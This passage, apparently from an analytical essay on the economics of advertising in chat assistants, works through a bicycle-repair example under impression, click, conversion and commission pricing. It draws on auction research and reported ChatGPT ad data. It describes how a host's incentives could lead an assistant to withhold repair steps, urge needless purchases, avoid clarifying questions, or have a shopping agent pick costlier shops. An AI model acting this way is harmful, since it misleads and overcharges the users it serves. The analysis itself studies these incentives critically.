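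How far quality rises depends on the effort of going to another search engine compared with the effort of clicking another link on the same page. When switching takes much more effort, a user whose free link fails will stay and try the ad, so winning the first visit is valuable and both companies offer the best free link they can. When switching is easy, very good free links work against the company that shows them, because a user whose first free link fails will try the rival's free link before any ad. Taylor finds a ceiling in that case:

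highest quality = quality of the ad × (1 + cost of switching ÷ cost of a click)

If the ad satisfies 30% of users and switching takes as much effort as one click, the ceiling is 60%.

Loyal users weaken competition because each search engine can keep many of them without matching its rival's quality. Taylor models this loyalty by letting some people find one search engine more convenient and others prefer its rival. In this version of the model, the free link is no better than the ad unless the ad satisfies fewer than about 10% of users, and even then the free link satisfies less than a third of users. Low quality is also easier to sustain when the two sites show different ads, because a search engine can still sell a click to someone who visits it second. In the journal version, *Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines* (2013), Taylor warns that changes that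 look good for competition can lower quality.

This suggests that competition between several chat assistants isn't enough unless users notice when an answer is worse than it could have been, and enough of them switch. The model assumes that users know the quality of every link in advance, but Brin and Page thought that even experts found search engines hard to evaluate. A person who asks why a bicycle chain slips may know too little to recognise a poor answer. Saved chats and habit could also keep people using one assistant.

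A competitor without ads, such as Claude, has no ad clicks to protect. If it gives complete answers and users can tell the difference, a host that relies on ads has to match those answers or lose users. At the example's rates, though, reply E earns more than reply A until about four in five of the users who would otherwise have come back stay away.

Some unfinished answers are less profitable in a chat assistant than in a search engine, because the user can ask the assistant for what is missing. A user who reads a diagnosis without repair steps may find it easier to type one more question than to visit a shop. The omission then produces another reply instead of a click, which makes reply E more like reply B. The host is less likely to lose the click when the user doesn't notice the omission. If the assistant never mentions that adjusting the gears might stop the chain slipping, the user has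 no reason to ask about it and may buy a new chain.

### Subjects where clicks are expensive

Revenue also depends on the price of each click, so click pricing rewards conversations about subjects where advertisers bid a lot. An advertiser can afford to bid more when each sale brings in more profit or more of its visitors buy. A company selling business software for thousands of dollars a year may pay far more for a visitor than a shop selling bicycle chains.

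Advertisers report widely varying prices per click on ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*, gave a range of $3 to $22. LeClear (2026), in *Should You Advertise on ChatGPT?*, reported that an advertising agency paid an average of $13 to advertise its own services to people interested in Google Ads agencies. Rijo described one account that paid $1.72.

A range this wide could change the order of the five replies. Suppose the first ad under reply C still earns $3 per click, but the three ads shown after the conversation turns to a cycling tour come from travel companies that pay more. If those companies paid more than about $7.33 per click, the change of topic would earn more than the unfinished answer. It would bring higher-priced clicks as well as extra impressions.

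The assistant could also favour subjects with higher ad prices without obviously changing the topic. A user who has fallen off a bicycle might want to know how to treat a graze, whether to replace the helmet or how to claim compensation, and a good answer could cover all three. If lawyers bid more than helmet makers, a host paid by the click earns more when the answer dwells on compensation.

The reported prices are weak evidence of how large this reward is, because they vary between advertisers as well as between subjects. An advertiser whose ad attracts few clicks pays more for each one. If two ads each beat a runner-up with a score of 4 cents, an ad with a 0.2% click rate pays $20 per click and an ad with a 2% click rate pays $2, but both earn the host 4 cents per impression. The $22 clicks may therefore come from unappealing ads rather than lucrative subjects. OpenAI's *Frequently asked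 questions* for advertisers says the company has no performance benchmarks yet by advertiser, industry or type of campaign, so outsiders can't easily separate the two explanations.

### Whether to wait before choosing an ad

An ad system learns more about what a user wants as the conversation goes on, so a host paid by the click can get more clicks by waiting to choose an ad. But Banchio, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) found in *Ads in Conversations* that waiting can reduce the host's revenue, depending on how the auction sets the price.

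In the basic model, the host shows one ad during a conversation and chooses between two advertisers. Each ad is either a good match, which the user will click, or a bad match, which the user will ignore. At the start everyone knows only the odds that an ad is a good match, and the conversation gradually reveals which ads are. The advertisers bid before the conversation begins and can't change their bids later. The host tells them whether it will hold a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, or a second-price auction. It doesn't promise to run the auction at a particular time, because advertisers could hardly check whether it did.

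Suppose both advertisers bid $4 per click, and each ad has a 50% chance of being a good match. If the host runs the auction immediately, both ads score $2. The winner pays $4 per click under either set of rules, and the user clicks half the time, so the host expects to earn $2.

If the host waits until it knows which ads match, there are three possible outcomes:

| Result of waiting | Chance | Second-price revenue | First-price revenue |
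|---|---|---|---|
| Both ads match | 1/4 | $4 | $4 |
| One ad matches | 1/2 | $0 | $4 |
| Neither ad matches | 1/4 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $1 | $3 |

When only one ad matches, the other scores zero, so the matching advertiser pays nothing in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, it still pays its bid of $4. Waiting therefore cuts expected revenue from $2 to $1 in the second-price auction but raises it from $2 to $3 in the first-price auction.

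The same happens with other bids. The expected revenue from a second-price auction is the lower of the two scores, and from a first-price auction it is the higher one. As the host learns more, each score may go up or down, but its average stays the same. The gap between the two scores tends to widen, which lowers the average of the lower score and raises the average of the higher one. If bids are fixed, a host that uses a second-price auction does best to choose the ad immediately, and a host that uses a first-price auction does best to wait.

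Users see better ads when the host waits. In the example, three quarters of them get an ad that matches what they want, compared with half if the host chooses at once. But a host that runs a second-price auction earns more by showing the less suitable ads.

#### How advertisers change their bids

The first-price auction looks better for the host when both bids stay at $4, as they do in the example. In practice, advertisers would expect the host to wait. They would also know that the other ad may prove a bad match before the auction takes place, in which case even a very low bid would win. They would therefore bid less than a click is worth to them, which economists call bid shading.

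Suppose instead that each advertiser's value for a click is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $6, and each ad still has a one-half chance of matching. By Banchio and colleagues' formula, an advertiser that values a click at $4 bids only 80 cents in the first-price auction, compared with $2 if both ads were certain to match.

In the second-price auction, which the host runs at once, advertisers bid what a click is worth to them. The host expects to earn $1.00 there, compared with 50 cents in the first-price auction. More generally, Banchio and colleagues prove that

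second-price revenue ÷ first-price revenue = 1 ÷ chance that an ad matches

The second-price auction earns twice as much when that chance is one half and ten times as much when it is one tenth.

#### Adding a minimum price

The order can reverse again if the host sets a reserve price, or minimum bid. The best reserve in this example is $3. The advertiser that values a click at $4 then bids about $3.05 instead of 80 cents. Advertisers with values below $3 drop out, but the higher bids more than make up for their absence. The host expects to earn about $1.38 from the first-price auction, more than the second-price auction earned without a reserve.

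No other way of selling the ad would earn the host more in this model. A second-price auction with a reserve can earn as much, and does in this example, at least when bad matches become apparent at random times. But for some distributions of values it earns less than the first-price auction. This can happen when some advertisers value clicks at more than twice the reserve. If both bids are that high, the host prefers to run the auction early, while both advertisers are still competing. Each advertiser would rather the host wait, since the other ad might drop out, so each has a reason to bid less than its true value.

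The host still runs a second-price auction early when users may leave at any moment, because that risk gives it more reason not to wait. With more than two advertisers, the host may wait for some information even in a second-price auction, because losing one bidder still leaves others to set the price. In the version with several advertisers that Banchio and colleagues analyse, the host never waits longer than in a first-price auction.

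#### What this could mean for clarifying questions

The model covers when the host places the ad. In it, the assistant doesn't choose what to write, so any conclusion about the assistant's questions is an inference.

Suppose the assistant could ask whether the bicycle has external gears or a hub gear before it explains why the chain slips. The answer would help the user, but it might also rule out one of the two shops that want to advertise parts. In a second-price auction with few bidders and a low reserve, the remaining shop would then pay less. The host would therefore have a financial reason to prefer that the assistant not ask.

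An easier option would also be to let the assistant ask the question and choose the ad before the user answers. The user would get a better reply, and both shops would still compete. A specific answer could attract new bidders, such as a hub-gear specialist who doesn't want to advertise to everyone with a bicycle. Because ChatGPT can show ads under several replies, OpenAI doesn't have to pick a single moment for its auction.

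OpenAI uses a second-price auction, and Seer Interactive rated fewer than half of ChatGPT's ads as on topic. Loose matching keeps more advertisers in each auction, as the model predicts. But a new ad system with a limited number of ads would probably match them loosely anyway.

### Clicks that bring no sales

An advertiser that pays for clicks usually wants sales, and may lower its bid if the clicks don't produce any. The bicycle example assumes that 2% of people who click go on to buy, whether they read the complete answer or the one without repair steps. Each click is then worth the same to the advertiser, so it has no reason to pay less for clicks from reply E.

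Suppose instead that reply E brings more clicks but no more buyers. Out of 10,000 users who read the complete answer, 100 click and two buy, while out of 10,000 who read the unfinished answer, 500 click and two buy. Each click from reply E is then worth a fifth as much to the advertiser. If the advertiser cut what it pays for those clicks from $3 to 60 cents per click, reply E would earn 3 cents per user, the same as reply A earns at $3, and the reward for the unfinished answer would disappear.

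Advertisers may find it hard to lower their bids only for clicks that come from unfinished answers. OpenAI doesn't share conversations with them, so an advertiser can see that its clicks lead to few sales but not that the worst ones came from unfinished answers. It would probably lower its bid for the whole campaign. The host would then earn less from complete answers too, but the loss would come later and be hard to trace to the replies that caused it.

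Advertisers already have reasons to bid less on ChatGPT. Rijo reported that a visit from a ChatGPT ad earned shops $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad. To give the same return as Google's ads, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* that most advertisers in the American data saw no sales from ChatGPT ad visits. In late November, Osmundson (2026) advised advertisers in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* to judge the ads by sales and qualified leads (likely customers), because cheap clicks can mislead.

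None of this shows that ChatGPT's answers were incomplete. Many people who clicked may have been doing early research. LeClear's agency got no conversions from 92 clicks, and he suggested that most serious professionals have paid plans and so never see the ads. His test was also too small to prove much, since even if 2% of clicks led to a sale, 92 clicks would produce no sales about one time in six.

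If an advertiser pays per click but chooses a conversion goal, an answer that attracts only curious visitors becomes less valuable to the host.

### Users who learn to ignore ads

A user who wants to know how to repair a chain, clicks an ad and finds only chains for sale may be less likely to click the next ad. Google's researchers call a lasting fall in people's willingness to click "ads blindness", and a lasting rise "sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they measured both.

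Changes in users' habits are hard to measure because a change to the ads affects clicks immediately and habits gradually. The researchers gave one group of users a different set of ads, usually for about three months, and then showed that group and a control group the same ads again. If the groups still clicked at different rates, the difference came from what users had learned during the experiment.

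This method gives no results until the experiment is over, so each day the researchers also showed the new ads to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old ones. They compared each sample with the group that had seen the new ads for weeks to track the change in habits as it happened.

Reported results from ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them show that people became more or less willing to click depending on the average quality of the ads they had seen. Their willingness changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level. Short tests therefore give too favourable a picture of changes that bring more clicks on worse ads.

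In response, Google adjusted the ranking formula in its ad auction in 2011 to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, with more weight on whether users were satisfied after they clicked. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures.

The same kind of learning could make click-baiting answers unprofitable. Suppose a host gives reply E in one conversation out of ten and reply A, the complete answer, in the rest. Ten conversations then earn 42 cents, compared with 30 cents if all ten used reply A. If users responded by clicking 29% less often on all of the host's ads, the host would lose that gain. Most of the lost revenue would come from ads under complete answers, so a team that looked only at reply E would miss most of it.

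An experiment on Facebook also suggests that the quality of ads matters to users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 people to install a browser extension that either hid most ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6%. Replacing the targeted ads sharply reduced clicks and also reduced long-run use of Facebook. People seemed to tolerate many ads as long as the ads were relevant to them.

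Both studies changed the ads but not the free content, so they don't show how people react to incomplete answers. Ad blindness discourages a host from sending users to disappointing pages, but it may not discourage leaving information out of answers. If the ad under reply E led to a clear repair video, the user would get the missing steps and might become more willing to click ads. Withholding the steps would then remain profitable, and the advertiser would get the credit for an answer the assistant could have given.

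## Paying per conversion and the reward for moving users towards a purchase

When advertisers pay by the conversion, a click earns the host nothing unless the user goes on to buy or sign up. The host's revenue is

revenue = impressions × click rate × conversion rate × price per conversion

The purchase usually happens on another company's website, but the assistant can still affect the conversion rate. Someone who arrives at a shop already convinced that a new chain will solve the problem is more likely to buy one.

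ChatGPT doesn't offer advertisers a price per conversion, and large ad platforms have mostly moved to optimized cost per click (oCPC) and optimized cost per mille (oCPM), according to *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024). But an assistant that took a commission on sales would earn money in much the same way as one paid per conversion.

### The five replies at $60 a sale

At a CPA of $60, the five replies to the question about the slipping bicycle chain earn:

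| Reply | Sales per 10,000 users | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|
| A: complete answer | 2 | 1.2 cents |
| B: partial answer and a question | 3 | 1.8 cents |
| C: answer, then a cycling tour | 2.4 | 1.44 cents |
| D: advice to replace the parts | 24 | 14.4 cents |
| E: diagnosis without the repair | 10 | 6 cents |

Under conversion pricing, advice to replace the parts earns the most, twelve times as much as the complete answer. It earns more than the unfinished diagnosis if more than about 3.3% of the people who click then buy.

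Under conversion pricing, the host earns only 1.2 cents from the unfinished diagnosis if, as in the earlier example, the extra clicks bring no extra buyers. It loses the other 4.8 cents immediately, whereas under click pricing it would lose nothing until the advertiser lowered its bid.

Making a conversation longer earns very little by itself. After computing costs of a third of a cent per reply, the complete answer earns 0.87 cents. The partial answer earns 0.80 cents and the topic turn 0.11 cents, even with an ad under every reply. If only a quarter of the later replies carry ads, the partial answer and the topic turn both lose money.

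A long conversation can still be profitable for the host if it makes a sale more likely. If an advertiser pays $60 per sale, one extra sale covers the computing cost of 18,000 replies. The host can therefore afford a long discussion of which bicycle to buy, but has little reason to pay for talk about cycling that is unlikely to lead to a sale.

### Which advice leads to a sale

Reply D is good advice for someone whose chain is worn out. Suppose 30% of the people who ask have a worn chain, and the assistant can tell which ones from their description of the problem. If it advises only those people to replace the parts and gives everyone else the complete answer, the host earns an average of 5.16 cents per user. If it advises everyone to replace the parts, and they are all equally likely to buy, the average rises to 14.4 cents, and the increase comes entirely from people who don't need new parts.

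Under click pricing, the host gains when the assistant leaves out any step that users will click to find, whereas under conversion pricing it gains when the assistant leaves out remedies that compete with a purchase. If a user's bicycle chain is slipping, full instructions for fitting a new one might help sales, but mentioning that half a turn of the cable adjuster sometimes fixes the problem might prevent a sale.

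A short list of options can have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of users will buy one of the products the assistant lists, choosing evenly among them. If it lists five products and one belongs to an advertiser, 2% of users buy from that advertiser. If it lists only two, 5% do. Many users want a short list, so its length is weak evidence of a commercial motive, and which products the assistant leaves out is stronger evidence.

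A host paid per conversion has a reason to urge users to buy soon, because a delayed purchase may earn it nothing. The user might find a cheaper shop or decide to keep the old chain. Hosts also usually credit an ad only for purchases within a set period (the attribution window). If that window is seven days, a purchase on the tenth day earns no fee. A warning to replace a worn chain soon can be sound advice, since a worn chain damages the sprockets, but the same warning would earn the host just as much if the chain had plenty of life left.

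#### Flat fees and commissions

So far the host has earned the same $60 whatever the user buys. A commission, which is a share of the price, can make more expensive products more profitable for the host. Suppose the commission is 8%, and out of 10,000 users, 24 would buy a $30 chain if the assistant recommended it, while 12 would buy a $90 chain if it recommended that instead. The host would earn $57.60 by recommending the cheaper chain and $86.40 by recommending the more expensive one, even though the latter sells half as often.

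With a flat fee, the cheaper chain would earn twice as much as the more expensive one. But flat fees don't remove the bias entirely, because in an auction a shop can bid more for sales of products with higher profit margins.

Paying per sale can also raise the price the user pays, as Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in *Double Marginalization in Performance-Based Advertising*. A shop that pays for each sale treats the fee as part of the cost of the product. Suppose it buys chains for $20, can sell 40 a week at $60, and loses one weekly sale for every dollar it adds to the price. Without ad fees, its most profitable price is $60. If it pays the host $10 per sale, its most profitable price rises to $65, and it sells 35 chains a week.

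The host then earns $350 a week. If the shop paid the same $350 for impressions, it would have no reason to raise its price, because the bill would be the same however many chains it sold. Buyers would save $5 each, and the shop would earn $25 a week more. A conversion fee raises the price less when most of a shop's customers come from elsewhere and it charges everyone the same price.

### When a sale is good for the user

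Many sales happen because the product suits the buyer, and conversion pricing rewards the host for finding those buyers. It also removes the reward for some useless clicks. *Skewed Bidding in Pay Per Action Auctions for Online Advertising*, by Agarwal, Athey and Yang, gives the example of a hotel in Paris whose ad appears when people search for Paris Hilton. Under click pricing, the hotel may pay for many clicks from people who don't want a room. If it paid per booking, it would pay nothing for those clicks, and the host would earn more by showing a different ad.

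A host's interests are closer to the user's if it must refund the fee when the user returns the product. But returns would have to be very common to change how the five replies rank by earnings. At the example's rates, advice to replace the parts earns more than the complete answer until about 92% of buyers return them. Few people return an oily chain, and many would never learn that they hadn't needed a new one, because a mechanic who fits the chain will probably also adjust the gears, which may be what stops the slipping.

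Advertisers could also tie the fee to repeat business. Instead of paying $60 for each new subscriber, the maker of a cycling app could pay $5 for each month a subscriber stays. The host would earn $10 from someone who cancels after two months and $60 from someone who stays for a year. This would reward the host for recommending apps that people keep using, but also apps that are hard to cancel, so the terms work best when cancelling is easy.

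Advertisers' choice of payment scheme can also work against users. *CPC/CPA Hybrid Bidding in a Second Price Auction* (Edelman and Lee, 2008) models a host that lets each advertiser choose between paying per click and paying per purchase but cannot see how well each advertiser's site converts. In the model, advertisers whose sites convert best prefer to pay per click, while those whose sites convert less well prefer to pay per purchase.

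For example, one shop might sell to 4% of its visitors and another to 1%. At $60 per sale, a visitor costs the first shop $2.40 on average and the second 60 cents. If both could instead pay $1.50 per click, the first would choose to pay per click and the second per sale. A host that offers both schemes may therefore depend heavily for its conversion revenue on shops that sell to fewer of their visitors, and these shops need more help from the assistant to make a sale.

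### Which ad gets the credit

If the last ad that a user clicked gets all the credit for a sale, the host can earn a fee without influencing the purchase. Suppose someone who has already decided to buy a chain from a particular shop asks the assistant when it closes, and the shop's ad appears below the reply. The user clicks the ad to avoid typing the address and orders the chain, and the host earns $60 for a sale the shop would have made anyway.

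Paying per conversion rewards a host for showing ads close to the moment of purchase. The assistant could do this by returning to a product the user has already chosen, or by offering to find the shop's page. Both can be useful to the user, but the shop may pay for a sale it would have made anyway.

Counting view-through conversions makes it easier for the host to get credit for sales the ad didn't cause. Suppose a million people see an ad for a large shop, and 0.1% of them would have bought something there within a week even without the ad. If the host gets credit for all 1,000 sales, it earns $60,000 for an ad that had no effect. It could earn more by showing the ad to more of the shop's customers, so conversion pricing would again reward impressions.

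#### The eBay experiments

eBay found out how many of its advertised sales would have happened anyway by switching off its search ads. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe the results. In March 2012 the company stopped buying ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included the word "eBay", while keeping them on Google for comparison. Free links picked up 99.5% of the lost clicks. Almost everyone who had been clicking the ads reached eBay without them.

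eBay also tested ads for searches that didn't include its name, such as searches for a type of product. It turned off these ads on Google in about 30% of market areas in the United States and compared sales there with sales in similar areas that kept the ads. The ads had raised sales by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Blake and colleagues estimated the return on the spending at −63%, so each dollar brought back about 37 cents. Estimates made without an experiment were above 1,600%, because they counted purchases by people who were already likely to buy.

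The ads did influence people who were new to eBay or seldom used it. But eBay spent most of the money on clicks from frequent customers, and the ads didn't change their purchases. eBay was also already well known, so its experiments are weaker evidence about small shops. An assistant that introduces someone to an unfamiliar bicycle shop may deserve the credit for the sale.

Advertisers on ChatGPT can upload customers' email addresses to create ad audiences, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*. A shop that aimed its ads at that list would reach many people like eBay's frequent customers, and its reported conversion rate would probably look excellent. EMARKETER advises advertisers not to spend much more on ChatGPT until its reporting and attribution give clearer proof of results.

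#### Paying only for extra sales

An advertiser can run its own version of eBay's test by withholding an ad from a random group of users and comparing their purchases with those of users who were shown it. It could then pay the host only for the additional sales. The host would earn nothing for sales that would have happened anyway, such as one to the customer who asked when the shop closed.

This would fix the attribution problem but not the reward for commercial framing. A person whose chain only needs adjusting would not have bought a new one without encouragement, so a sale to that person would still count as extra. If the test varied only the ad, it would also credit the ad with sales that the assistant's advice made possible. When the assistant tells everyone to replace the chain, more people look for a shop, and an ad can bring in more of them as customers.

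### Sales that advertisers don't report

An advertiser that reports only half of its sales at first pays half as much in fees. But the auction ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted conversion rate, so once the host's prediction falls by half, the advertiser has to double its bid to keep its place, and the saving disappears.

Cheating is harder to prevent when advertisers can bid on several actions. In the system that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the host multiplies each bid by the predicted rate of that action and adds up the results. Suppose a bicycle shop bids separately for newsletter sign-ups and purchases. The host predicts that 1% of impressions will lead to a sign-up and 1% to a purchase, but the shop knows that the true rate for sign-ups is only 0.5%. If it needs a score of 4 cents to win, it could bid in either of these ways:

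| Bid per sign-up | Bid per purchase | Score | Expected payment per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.00 | 4 cents | 3 cents |
| $3.90 | $0.10 | 4 cents | 2.05 cents |

The shop saves money by bidding more for the action whose likelihood the host has overestimated. Agarwal and colleagues call this skewed bidding. Shops that dislike risk do less of it, because an unexpected run of sign-ups would be expensive.

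A shop can also create the error itself. It could break the sign-up link on its website or falsely mark a product as out of stock, then bid heavily on the action that nobody can complete. Agarwal and colleagues describe a strategy in which the shop first reports only sign-ups, so that the host expects more of them. The shop then bids high on sign-ups and the minimum on purchases, but reports only purchases. It then swaps the two actions and repeats the process, so it keeps winning the auction and never pays more than the minimum price. In a less extreme version, which needs no broken links or false reports, the shop alternates discounts on two products and uses its advance knowledge of which one will sell.

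As a result, ads can go to the shops whose rates the host has misjudged most, and shops that bid honestly can lose. The host doesn't necessarily earn less, because its errors sometimes favour a weaker bidder and force a stronger one to pay more.

Agarwal and colleagues expected platforms to deal with the problem by allowing bids on only one action. They also considered requiring each advertiser to report a fixed total number of actions per impression, with a minimum for each type. In their model, the right advertiser then wins and pays the right average price. But this amounts to charging for every impression, plus a bonus for a sale, so advertisers lose much of the protection that made paying per action attractive.

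Unreported sales reduce the host's reward for everything that leads to a purchase, including good recommendations. They also give the host a reason to move checkout into the chat, where it can count sales itself.

### How often ChatGPT's ads lead to purchases

The most detailed figures come from the October working paper by Kaiser and Schulze. In their data, 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT ads led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% from Google search ads, according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). At publicly reported prices, each dollar spent on ads brought shops 52 cents of revenue on ChatGPT and $3.40 on Google search.

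The data on paid visits cover 387 websites, 102 of which had complete revenue data. Of those advertisers, 82% recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. At a conversion rate of 0.37%, though, a shop with 200 visits has almost a 50% chance of making no sales.

The measured rate is far below the 2% that the bicycle example assumes for most replies. If 0.37% of the people who clicked the ad under the complete answer then bought, the reply would earn 0.22 cents at $60 per sale, less than the third of a cent it costs to compute.

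The same figures suggest why OpenAI might prefer to charge for clicks. A $60 fee per purchase would bring in an average of 22 cents per visit, compared with the $1.72 per click that Rijo reported for one large account. At that click price, the shop would spend about $465 on ads for each purchase, so OpenAI would need advertisers willing to pay a fee of about that much per purchase to earn the same revenue.

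The rate may be low partly because many users are still a long way from buying. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, found that 83% of the queries that triggered ads in ChatGPT would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad, as reported in PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search*. Some of these users may buy later through another channel. If they click another company's ad last, ChatGPT's ad gets no credit, even if it introduced them to the product. Attribution can therefore understate the value of an early ad as well as overstate that of a late one. Either way, a host paid per conversion gains if its assistant moves a user from exploring to being ready to order.

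Visits from unpaid links in ChatGPT's answers performed substantially better than visits from its ads, according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. In an earlier paper, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze found that the conversion rate of unpaid visits rose over time but the average order became smaller, so revenue per visit grew only moderately. They think people were getting better at using the assistant to shop.

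The difference between paid and unpaid links might tempt a host to integrate ads more closely into the answers. Schulze says this could make the ads more effective but also undermine users' trust. The comparison doesn't show how much paid links would gain from this. People may follow the unpaid links because they think no one has paid for them, and the assistant may include those links mostly when the user is already looking for a product.

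### When the assistant makes the purchase

If the user can buy inside the chat, the host doesn't need an ad or a click to earn money from the sale. It can charge the shop a commission instead, and its revenue is then

revenue = number of purchases × average price × commission rate

OpenAI tried this with Instant Checkout, which it launched in September 2025 with sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) describes the feature as a way to earn money from ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing. Users asked for a product, got recommendations and could pay participating merchants without leaving the app, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). The merchants handled delivery and returns, and Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in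 ChatGPT”* says OpenAI offered them the service for a "small fee".

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it stressed that its product rankings were impartial, but few merchants joined. In early March 2026, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Less than 1% of users bought through the feature, compared with an industry average of 3 to 4%, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI removed it on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, and directed shoppers to retailers' own apps and websites.

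OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents make purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the service is initially available to Pro subscribers in the United States through dots, the company's personal agents. A user adds a card once and approves each purchase with a security check, such as a fingerprint scan. The shop sets the price and handles returns. OpenAI takes no share of sales for now, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

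Under these terms, OpenAI earns no commission when a dot chooses a more expensive product. Pro subscribers see no ads, so Wallet and ChatGPT's ad business currently serve different users.

A commission would give the host a reason to favour the shop that pays it more. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a bicycle chain. One shop sells a suitable chain for $25 and pays the host 2%, while another sells the same chain for $32 and pays 8%. The host earns 50 cents from the first sale and $2.56 from the second. A user who sees an ad still has to click and decide to buy, but one who uses an agent may check the item and the total and approve the payment without ever learning about the cheaper shop.

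OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance and leave them entirely to an agent, within limits on spending, time or type of product. A spending limit would protect the user from a very large bill, but the agent could still choose a more expensive product within it. If the user allows up to $50 for a chain and the host takes 5%, the host earns $1.25 on a $25 chain and $2.40 on a $48 chain.

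Inquisitr reports that Amazon, Delta and United refuse purchases or bookings by agents, and that Amazon wants customers to use its own agent, Alexa. If the cheapest suitable chain is on Amazon, a dot can't buy it. It could still tell the user where to find it, but a host that relied on commissions would earn nothing from that advice.

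## Optimised bidding, and whether the unit of billing matters

In the bicycle example, the topic turn earns the most when advertisers pay for impressions, the unfinished diagnosis when they pay for clicks, and the advice to replace the parts when they pay for sales. This assumes that an impression or a click costs the same whichever reply the ad appears under. An advertiser with a conversion goal still pays for clicks or impressions, but the ad system bids more for the ones it expects to lead to a sale. The delivery goal can then matter more than the billed event.

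### How the ad system turns a conversion bid into a click bid

According to OpenAI's help page *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, an advertiser setting up this type of campaign first chooses whether to pay for clicks (oCPC) or impressions (oCPM). It then picks one conversion event, such as a purchase, and sets a Bid Cap, the most it is willing to bid for that event. To change the billing option or the event later, it must create a new campaign.

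OpenAI doesn't charge the Bid Cap for a conversion. The ad system combines it with a prediction of how likely the user is to convert, and uses the result to bid in the auction. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact calculation, but the usual one is

click bid = conversion bid × conversion rate per click

impression bid = click bid × click rate

Suppose a parts shop bids $60 per sale. After reply D, which advises replacing the parts, 8% of the people who click go on to buy, so the system can bid $4.80 per click. After reply C, which turns to a cycling tour, only 1% of those who click buy, so the bid falls to $0.60 per click.

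OpenAI's developer guide of the same title, *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, calls the conversion bid an "optimization input". According to the guide, the system also considers the ad's quality, its relevance and the chance of a click.

### Why OpenAI recommends paying for impressions

OpenAI tells advertisers with a conversion goal that choosing click billing "will lower your conversions". With click billing, the ad system looks for people who will click and then buy. With impression billing it also looks for people who will see the ad and buy later without clicking it.

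In August OpenAI began reporting view-through conversions, counting purchases made within a day of seeing an ad, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* (2026). At first it kept them out of bidding and the main conversion total. By October it was using them to guide campaigns billed by impression.

OpenAI gives no figures for how many conversions an advertiser loses by choosing clicks. Some of the difference comes from counting, because a campaign can report more conversions when those that follow a view are included, even if the same people buy the same things. With impression billing, OpenAI also gets paid for ads that nobody clicks.

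Counting views changes the impression bid to

conversion bid × (click rate × conversion rate per click + view-through rate)

At $60 per conversion, each view-through conversion per 10,000 impressions adds 0.6 cents to the bid for every impression. Reply C gains four times as much as reply D because it has four impressions and reply D has one. If both replies have the same view-through conversion rate, reply C earns more than reply D once that rate exceeds 7.2 per 10,000 impressions. At ten per 10,000, reply C earns 25.4 cents per user and reply D earns 20.4 cents.

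This result holds only if the four ads come from different advertisers. If one shop's ad appears four times and the user buys once, there is only one purchase to credit. People who have just read that they need a new chain may also be more likely to buy without clicking, which would help reply D.

### The argument that billing makes no difference

If bids always matched what each impression was worth, the host would earn the same on average whichever event it billed. That conclusion rests on four premises:

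1. Advertisers, or the ad system bidding for them, know what an impression under each kind of reply is worth.
2. Bids follow that worth and change promptly when the replies change.
3. Advertisers and the host care about the average payment and not about how much it varies.
4. The choice of billed event doesn't change how anyone behaves.

With a $60 conversion bid, and counting only conversions that follow a click, the five replies then support these bids:

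| Reply | Click bid | Impression bid, as a CPM | Impressions per user | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete answer | $1.20 | $12.00 | 1 | 1.2 cents |
| B: partial answer and a question | $1.20 | $6.00 | 3 | 1.8 cents |
| C: answer, then a cycling tour | $0.60 | $3.60 | 4 | 1.44 cents |
| D: advice to replace the parts | $4.80 | $144.00 | 1 | 14.4 cents |
| E: diagnosis without the repair | $1.20 | $60.00 | 1 | 6 cents |

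The revenue column is the same as under conversion pricing. The topic turn still produces four impressions, but each now sells for less than a third of the price of an impression under the complete answer. The unfinished diagnosis still gets the most clicks, but each sells for a quarter of the price of a click under reply D.

The table assumes the winner pays its own bid, but a second-price auction gives the same result. Suppose the parts shop bids 14.4 cents for an impression under reply D, and the next-highest bid is 7.2 cents, from a repair service. The shop could pay 7.2 cents per impression, $2.40 per click or $30 per sale. Over 10,000 impressions, with 300 clicks and 24 sales, it pays $720 in each case.

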